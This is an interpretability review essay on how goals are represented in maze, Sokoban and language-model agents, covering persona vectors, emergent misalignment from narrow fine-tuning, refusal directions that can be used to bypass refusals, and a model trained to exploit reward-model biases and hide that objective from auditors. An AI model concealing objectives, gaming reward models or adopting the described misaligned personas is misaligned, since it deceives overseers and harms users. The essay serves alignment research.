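*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. Even this may be too simple, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers warned in an earlier blog post of the same title that the mouse's goals are "richer" than those two.

An agent that goes to different places in different mazes may have one set of preferences and face different options, rather than have several goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, then let them choose between pairs of objects, most of which had never earned them a reward. They gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another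 depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore close to a single consistent ranking, even though training had not required one.

Brown and Young trained most of these agents on one object and then on another. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage. An agent's goal may therefore depend on its whole training history, so a researcher who knows only the latest reward could look for the wrong goal.

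### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese goal in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid out like a map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in 11 of the channels moved with it.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved to its location in the second maze.

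In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched. The channels clearly affect behavior, mostly by carrying information about where the cheese is. The 40% understates this effect, because a new location often calls for the same first move and the mouse sometimes ignores cheese. But if the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero.

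A broader measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in the 11 channels from a random maze changed the probabilities by 1.26%, and swapping them in from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference. The original 11 channels therefore affected the moves more than the random ones did and were more sensitive to the cheese's location, but more than two-thirds of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the result was weaker than they would expect if the channels depended on the cheese's location alone.

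### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, putting a false location in them should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value, leaving the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went toward the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner.

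To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to each target. Long paths have more chances for a wrong move, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. For a two-step path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If the mouse made the right move with these probabilities at every step, the increase would double its chance of completing a ten-step path without error, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

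Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, since real cheese can affect all 128 channels, but the edits were also crude. Real cheese produces a pattern of positive and negative activations in each channel, whereas the researchers inserted a single number, and this difference may explain some of the gap. Copying the full activations of the 11 channels from a run with cheese on the target square would help separate the two explanations.

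### "Redundant, distributed, and retargetable"

Mini and colleagues described the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Each term applies only in a limited sense.

Eleven channels carry much the same information, so the representation is redundant. According to the earlier post, setting all of channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese, so other parts of the network must also have been guiding it there. But this redundancy doesn't show that the network has several mechanisms that could each guide the mouse on their own, because all 11 channels might feed a single later mechanism that chooses the move. The channels also may not be simple copies of each other. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, and other evidence suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

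The network's representation of the cheese is distributed in the sense that several channels repeat the same simple map, with one activation for each location. A researcher can see where the cheese is by looking at channel 55, without using a probe. This differs from the distributed representations that Hinton and colleagues described, in which one unit reveals little by itself.

The network is retargetable because one small edit can send the mouse somewhere new without retraining. But the control is only partial, because the edited network sometimes fails to send the mouse to the false cheese location, just as the original sometimes fails to send it to the real cheese.

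### Tracking cheese and wanting it

Even a mouse that flees from cheese could have these 11 channels, so they may carry the mouse's information about the maze rather than its desire for cheese. The redirection experiments do not settle this, because new information can change an agent's direction without changing its desire, as when a hungry person comes to believe that the restaurant is on the other side of town.

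In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They subtracted the second set from the first and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse was in the maze, the mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese. At first, the subtraction seemed to act directly on the mouse's desire for cheese.

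However, the details suggest that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the mouse. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved as it did with no cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, which makes sense if the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal would not change its behavior.

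On a functionalist account, the channels and the later layers together can still carry the goal. The channels supply a location and the rest of the network moves the mouse toward it, which functions as a desire for cheese in at least some mazes. Fodor's account requires a representation that plays the role of a desire, and the evidence for one is weaker. Training only rewarded the mouse for cheese, so the network did not need to record that it was seeking cheese, as long as its weights reliably sent the mouse toward the cheese wherever it appeared.

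### The missing corner goal

The researchers found no channels for the corner like those for the cheese. The corner never moves, so the network doesn't need a map that tracks it. A general tendency to move up and to the right, built into many weights, could produce much of the same behavior, in which case the goal would be tacit.

Mini and colleagues found a way to strengthen the mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that its open path reached farther into that corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, reported that the researchers could combine the top-right vector with the cheese vector to make the mouse ignore the cheese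 and be drawn to the corner.

Mini and colleagues suggested that the network represents how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes used to make the vector have different walls, so the vector may only represent that a path to the corner is open. If it represented the strength of the goal, subtracting it should also weaken the goal. So nobody has located the corner goal in the network, although it is easy to see in the mouse's behavior.

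### An agent whose target changes

An agent whose target changes has more need to keep track of the current one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers expected each object to have its own channels, like the cheese channels, but the same channels responded to all four objects at different average levels.

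In a maze with no locks, where the agent could take any object first, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time and still found its way around the maze. The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent has yet to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activations around that object rise toward zero. Raising all the activations therefore resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. In a separate test, the researchers set the activations for all but one arm of a maze to zero, and the agent always went to the remaining arm.

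The edit changed what the agent pursued while all the objects stayed in view, so it looks more like a change of goal than hiding the cheese does. But if the edit works by imitating a later stage of the game, it may have given the network another false belief, that the blue key has already been collected. A probe that identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy has the same weakness, because the order of the keys is fixed and the remaining objects determine the next target.

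The contrast with the cheese channels suggests that two maze agents can mark their targets in quite different ways. The key-collecting agent also had a smaller network and trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, so the contrast does not show that the number of targets caused the difference.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it a memory and several rounds of computation for each move, but no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

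Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never." The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

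The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Using the patterns that the probes had learned, they added the one for "never" to squares on the short route and the one for a suitable direction to the start of the long route. In the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases, and a similar edit made it push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. An edit counted as a success only if the player still solved the level, so the successful edits changed the plan but left the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets intact, which shows that finding a network's plan is not the same as finding its goal.

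Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) studied another Sokoban network with the same design and read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that record future paths, including separate ones for each direction of movement. A high activation in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. Erasing what these 59 carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Group size does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%.

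The weights between the path channels extend each route one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Eight of the other channels mainly mark the targets, much as the mouse's channels mark the cheese. They help stop routes from running past the targets. The goal seems to lie in the arrangement as a whole, in which the network represents where the targets are and its weights make routes begin and end there.

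The same network also has a tacit goal of taking short routes. Training penalized each step slightly, and the network usually does take short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels do not take a route's length into account. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network explicitly marks the targets it is trying to reach, while its preference for short routes is only a by-product of how it plans.

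The Sokoban work offers another explanation for channels that look redundant, which is that they partly do different jobs. The network has between three and six path channels for each direction in which a box can move. Some hold moves about ten or more steps away and others hold earlier moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square at different times. Having channels in several layers also lets a route grow by several squares before each move. The mouse's 11 cheese channels may also do partly different jobs.

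Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and similar weights for extending routes. This is evidence that networks with the same design tend to learn the same mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a network with a different design might learn a different algorithm.

### A language model in a grid world

Language models are designed very differently, and they can receive their goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mazes written as text, with A for the model's position, G for the goal and # for walls. The prompt told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant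 difference.

The researchers added a key to some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The stated goal therefore did not fully account for what the model pursued. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how to collect keys and open doors.

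The researchers then tried to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its activations. They gave a probe the activations from the end of the prompt, together with the coordinates of one square, and trained it to predict what was on that square. A probe with a hidden layer was correct about 70% of the time. It usually found the goal but also labeled neighboring squares as the goal, and its best prediction of the goal's position was on average less than two steps away. The walls were much less clear in the reconstructed map.

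A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, was right just 39.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues took this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the test's design could also explain the result. To label a square as the goal, a probe has to check whether the square's coordinates match the location stored in the activations, and a weighted sum cannot make that comparison even if the model stores the location in a simple way.

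The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Probe accuracy on the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (random guessing would give 25%). Activations from before the reasoning better predicted sequences of five or more moves. A researcher who looked only at the moment of decision would therefore find less information about where the goal is and more about the next move.

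The decoded maps may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a faulty map. But some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, so this figure overstates how many mistakes the map explains.

These probes all measure what the model represents about the maze and its next moves. None tests whether the model represents reaching G as its goal, so the question about the cheese channels also applies here.

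Editing the model was much harder than editing the mouse's network. The researchers made pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the correct move, then copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and several positions in the text. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but this is close to showing the model the other maze, so it reveals little about where the information lies.

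The networks' different designs may explain why editing one activation can redirect the mouse, while editing a whole layer fails to redirect the language model. The mouse's network has no memory and works through its layers in order, so everything it uses to choose a move must pass through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. A language model can read earlier parts of its text at every layer. If researchers change the goal's location in one layer, the model can still get the old location from the others.

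## Objectives and character traits inside language models

The language model in the text mazes received its goal in the prompt. Training can also give a language model lasting dispositions, such as a habit of flattering people, that appear in conversations about almost anything. Anyone looking for the mechanism that carries such a disposition has to distinguish a topic the model represents, a trait it shows and a goal it pursues. A model that summarizes an essay on flattery represents the topic but may be blunt with its users. A model that praises every poem it reads has the trait, and it may also be using praise to pursue a goal, such as getting high ratings. A model with that goal would become harsh if it learned that raters had begun to prefer harsh criticism, while a model with only the trait would keep praising.

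### Computing a direction for a trait

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits. To find the vector for flattery, researchers instruct a model to flatter the user and collect its answers to a set of questions. They then instruct it not to flatter and collect a second set of answers. They average the activations of one layer over each set and subtract:

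persona vector = average with the trait − average without the trait

Suppose the layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) in the flattering answers and (1, 2) in the others. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1). To steer the model toward flattery, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations at every step as the model writes. Adding 0.5 times the vector changes activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

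Chen and colleagues computed vectors for seven traits in two models, including evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucination (making things up). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that adding the evil vector made a model misbehave and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior. Chen and colleagues could also use the vectors to predict how further training would change a model's character.

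Steering affected only some of the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues tested. An automatic judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points with steering. Another 24 started at 70 or higher and rose by no more than 10, including all nine traits about how a model carries out tasks. Zeng and colleagues infer that these nine are part of the model's default way of working and are not separate directions. Their experiments support this only weakly, because a trait that already scores 95 has almost no room to rise. Subtracting the steering vectors to see whether the scores fall would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues only added them.

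One of the nine traits was being goal-oriented. This is a trait rather than a goal, because a model can work persistently on whatever task it receives without favoring any particular outcome across conversations.

Zeng and colleagues could not compute an evil vector for another model, gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the evil answers the method requires. They took the vector from a further-trained version of the model instead, and that vector worked in the original model. The standard method can therefore miss a direction that a network has.

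Whole characters also seem to differ along fairly few directions in a model's activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four perpendicular directions, out of thousands possible, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. In all three models, the most important direction separated roles that resemble a helpful assistant from roles that do not.

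### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

The most closely studied trait of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader list of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misbehavior disappeared.

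Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Their list had 2.1 million features, and they narrowed it down in three steps:

1. They gave 44 prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
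2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
3. They subtracted these directions in the fine-tuned models, which reduced misalignment.

The most powerful of the ten features was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The steering experiment shows that it affects a trait as well as representing a topic, because adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The increase in this feature's activity after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

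The feature's activity is distinct from the trait. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature became noticeably more active, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. Neither the feature nor the evil answers show that the model pursues a goal, since a model could recommend crimes in one conversation after another without steering events toward any outcome.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that models learn the characters from ordinary text and that fine-tuning later makes one of them more prominent.

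### What differently trained models share

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on different kinds of bad advice and computed a misalignment direction for each. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pairs of these directions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model using a direction from another.

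Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether emergently misaligned models also share the parts that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each moved the original model's activations along that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas three random sets of five heads would almost never share even one.

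When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, misalignment fell:

| Training topic | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The shared heads therefore function in much the same way in each copy, though the tests used only nine prompts. These heads are only part of the mechanism, since more than half of the medical copy's misalignment remained after the replacement.

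All three copies started as the same network, so this is a much weaker kind of convergence than finding the same mechanism in networks trained separately from random weights. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning uses something the original network already contains.

Nadaf found direct evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so differences in activations reflected the description rather than the words of the answers. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets and random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

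Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing the shared directions from its activations throughout training. It gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training examples, so it may have stayed aligned partly because it learned so little. This weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence for a compact carrier. Three attempts to remove the disposition by editing the weights after training failed.

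### Misalignment that returns by another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could cause or suppress emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning on bad advice, they penalized the model whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original model. Averaged over six subjects, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, and the model still learned to give bad advice on the subject it was trained on. The 20 features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but blocking them also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on other subjects.

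With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers, which the penalty did not directly affect, had learned to produce it. They froze those layers and trained again, but misalignment still returned. They also replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with those of the original model while it generated answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so its cause had to be present in layer 20 or earlier.

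They then searched layer 20 again and found new features that could steer misalignment. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training but did not fully prevent it. The evidence suggests that other features replaced the blocked ones during training.

This is one of the better candidates for multiple realization of a trait. The model shows the same broad misbehavior with or without the original 20 features, and interventions indicate that both the original and the alternative features matter. The alternative appeared only after more training, so this is not evidence that the original model already had a backup mechanism. The number of mechanisms also depends on how they are described. Both versions depend on layer 20, so there is one mechanism if we count by layer but at least two if we count by features.

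Other research has shown more generally that activation patterns inside a model can change a great deal while its behavior persists.

### Different directions or different traits?

Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on advice. Li and colleagues tested whether the similarity extends to other kinds of training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

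Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can therefore make another model more misaligned. If the second direction had been irrelevant to the medical model, removing it should have made little difference, and the experiment does not explain why misalignment increased.

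The format of the training data seems to explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice. In a Qwen model, the direction learned from this version had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction learned from the original. Across the models and datasets they tested, training in code format produced about half as much misalignment as in advice format.

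These results are evidence against a single mechanism only if the models share a single trait, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with different features also produced different misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The models may therefore have different mechanisms for different traits, which would not be multiple realization.

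The word "misalignment" is therefore too coarse to settle the question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) replaces a single misalignment score with separate measurements of eight behaviors. It cites evidence that the single score changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Li and colleagues also doubt that these models have a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each new prompt was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer it was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they told four ordinary models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. The correlation varied widely among those models, however, and in Olmo it was −0.66 with the evil instruction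 and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

A single mechanism could also explain the link with distance. Fine-tuning could push activations along one direction for every prompt, but push harder when the prompt resembles the training data. The unrelated directions in models trained on advice and code are better evidence against a universal mechanism.

Even within one model, the trait may be less stable than it appears. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found rapid recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The same experiments found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

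### Several directions for one trait

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is narrower and easier to measure than misalignment, and several directions in the same network do seem to carry it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) started with the refusal direction given by the usual difference between averages, then searched for others that also controlled refusal. Each new direction had to be independent of those already found, meaning that removing one barely changed how strongly the model represented the other. The search found several such directions, and intervening on them got past the model's refusals more often than intervening on random directions did, though directions found later were less effective.

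Finding several steering vectors with the same effect does not show that a model has several mechanisms for it, because the vectors may all act through the same one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that some changes in activations may have no effect on later layers. For example, if those layers use only the sum of two activations, adding (2, 0) has exactly the same effect as adding (3, −1), because both raise the sum by 2.

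Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and formality. The measured traits hardly changed, but the models' outputs did. In a Qwen model steered toward formality, the extra vector altered the next-word scores almost as much as the original steering had. Two interventions can therefore score about the same on a test of one trait and still affect the model's writing differently.

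### Representations closer to an end

Some representations in language models resemble ends on a small scale. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a Claude model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The feature represented the outcome in advance and helped to bring it about. It therefore has a good claim to be an explicit representation of an end, even under Fodor's strict standard, though the end applied only to one line of verse.

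Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found a broader candidate in 2026, a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing e-mail. When the model adopts an evil persona, the direction is strongly active for phishing.

This kind of direction ranks possible actions, so it is closer to a goal than a direction for sarcasm is. But it doesn't identify the model's goal. A model might prefer phishing because it makes money, because it hurts people, or because it is the sort of task an evil character would choose.

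### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a particular goal so that others could try to find it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents describing biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, and demonstrations of answers that exploited these biases. The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

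Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams may not have located the objective in the network. The training documents described the biases openly, so a team that found those documents and saw the model exploiting the biases could infer the objective without knowing how the model represented it.

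*Split Personality Training* (2026) added a second persona to a version of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B and trained that persona to report honestly on the main persona's answers. The second persona detected the exploitation of biases with 96% accuracy and could name the bias involved. The reported baseline was close to 0%.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe the behaviors it has learned. They trained these weights on hundreds of other versions of Llama with known, implanted behaviors. When they attached the weights to the model with the hidden objective and asked it 100 general questions, it described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without the added weights. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. One reason may be that the added weights were trained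 to report only one behavior per model, and so were not trained to name a purpose behind dozens of behaviors.

The 16 admissions are traces of the objective. A model could have 16 separate habits without an objective behind them, just as somebody can put chocolate in every recipe without caring about ratings. But one of the 16 involved a bias that the model had not been directly trained to exploit. The model applied what it knew about reward models to this new case, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

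Finding an internal feature for reward-model biases would not show that the model has the goal of exploiting them. The model was trained on many documents about these biases, so it would probably represent them as a topic even without that goal. A better test would be to remove the feature. If the feature carries the goal, the model should stop exploiting any of the biases, including those it was not trained to exploit, but still be able to explain them. If it can no longer explain them, the researchers may have removed only its knowledge of the biases.

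The same difficulty may affect a broader set of tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate each one. Using conversation alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. Its best result was 58.0%, with a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the target toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Most of these behaviors are traits, so the agent could often succeed without finding a goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results for implanted behaviors vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

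*AuditBench* compared models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it with models that had learned it from conversations demonstrating it. Tools that examined or changed activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the less secretive models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations (34.4% compared with 33.5%). A likely reason is that training on thousands of descriptions of a behavior leads a model to represent it as a topic, which the tools can detect. A model trained only on demonstrations may have the trait without representing it that way.

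## How one mechanism can serve different goals

A researcher who finds the mechanism behind a behavior may still not know its goal, because one mechanism can serve different goals. Dennett's thermostat could regulate the temperature of a house or the water in a tank, depending on what it is connected to. In a neural network, the information needed to identify the goal may be in another part of the network or outside it.

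### A planner with a replaceable target

The planner in the cheese maze has three inputs: a map, the agent's own square and the square in its target slot. Its instructions for labeling squares and choosing a step are not specific to cheese. If the slot holds the location of water, the same instructions take the agent there. Somebody who understood every weight involved in the labeling would know how the agent gets around the maze but not where it is trying to go.

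Reading the slot helps identify the network's goal, but it may not be enough. Suppose the slot holds square 37, where there is a piece of cheese. The rest of the network might fill the slot with the location of the nearest cheese, the location of the nearest food of any kind, or square 37 every time. To find out which, the researcher has to move the cheese or trace what writes to the slot.

In the blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using this separation to control AI systems. Researchers would find the network's general search process and its internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, then connect the two. The plan assumes the network contains both. Mini and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they redirected the maze-solving mouse by editing one activation.

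One commenter on the post objected that efficient planners are rarely so general. The chess program Stockfish combines a search through possible moves with specialized methods for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were changed to collecting pawns, the search would still work, but those methods and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth largely accepted that specialized methods are faster for most tasks, but answered that AI systems built around them would not have general abilities. Another commenter had made a similar objection about planners that use shortcuts to find routes. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate its own shortcuts for new targets. For example, it can ignore the walls of a maze and measure the straight-line distance to the target, which the real route can't be shorter than. The planner can use such estimates to try promising routes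 first, wherever the target is.

If the objection is right about trained networks, it is harder to redirect them to a new goal but easier to infer the goal they already have. How much a planner reveals about a goal depends on how far training has specialized it for that goal. A fully general planner reveals nothing about its target, while a table of solved chess endgames is strong evidence that a program is trying to win at chess.

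A researcher can also read a target correctly but mistake a subgoal for the goal. If the cheese is behind a locked door, the planner may first put the key's location in the slot. Replacing that location would change only one step of the plan. Wentworth distinguishes searches for subgoals from the "outermost call", the search that all the others serve.

### Parts that several tasks share

Language models also reuse smaller parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The second was to name the color of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 were the same for both tasks.

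In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The model uses the repetition differently in each task. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name, "John", is the wrong answer, so a group of "inhibition" heads steers the mover heads away from it. In the color task, the repeated word is "pencil", and a different group of heads uses it to steer the mover heads toward "blue".

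GPT-2 Medium named the right color only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their effect over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one similar head to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to those colors, as expected from the task with names. This required knowing the right answers, so it is not a practical way to improve the model, but it is good evidence that the heads can do the same job in both tasks.

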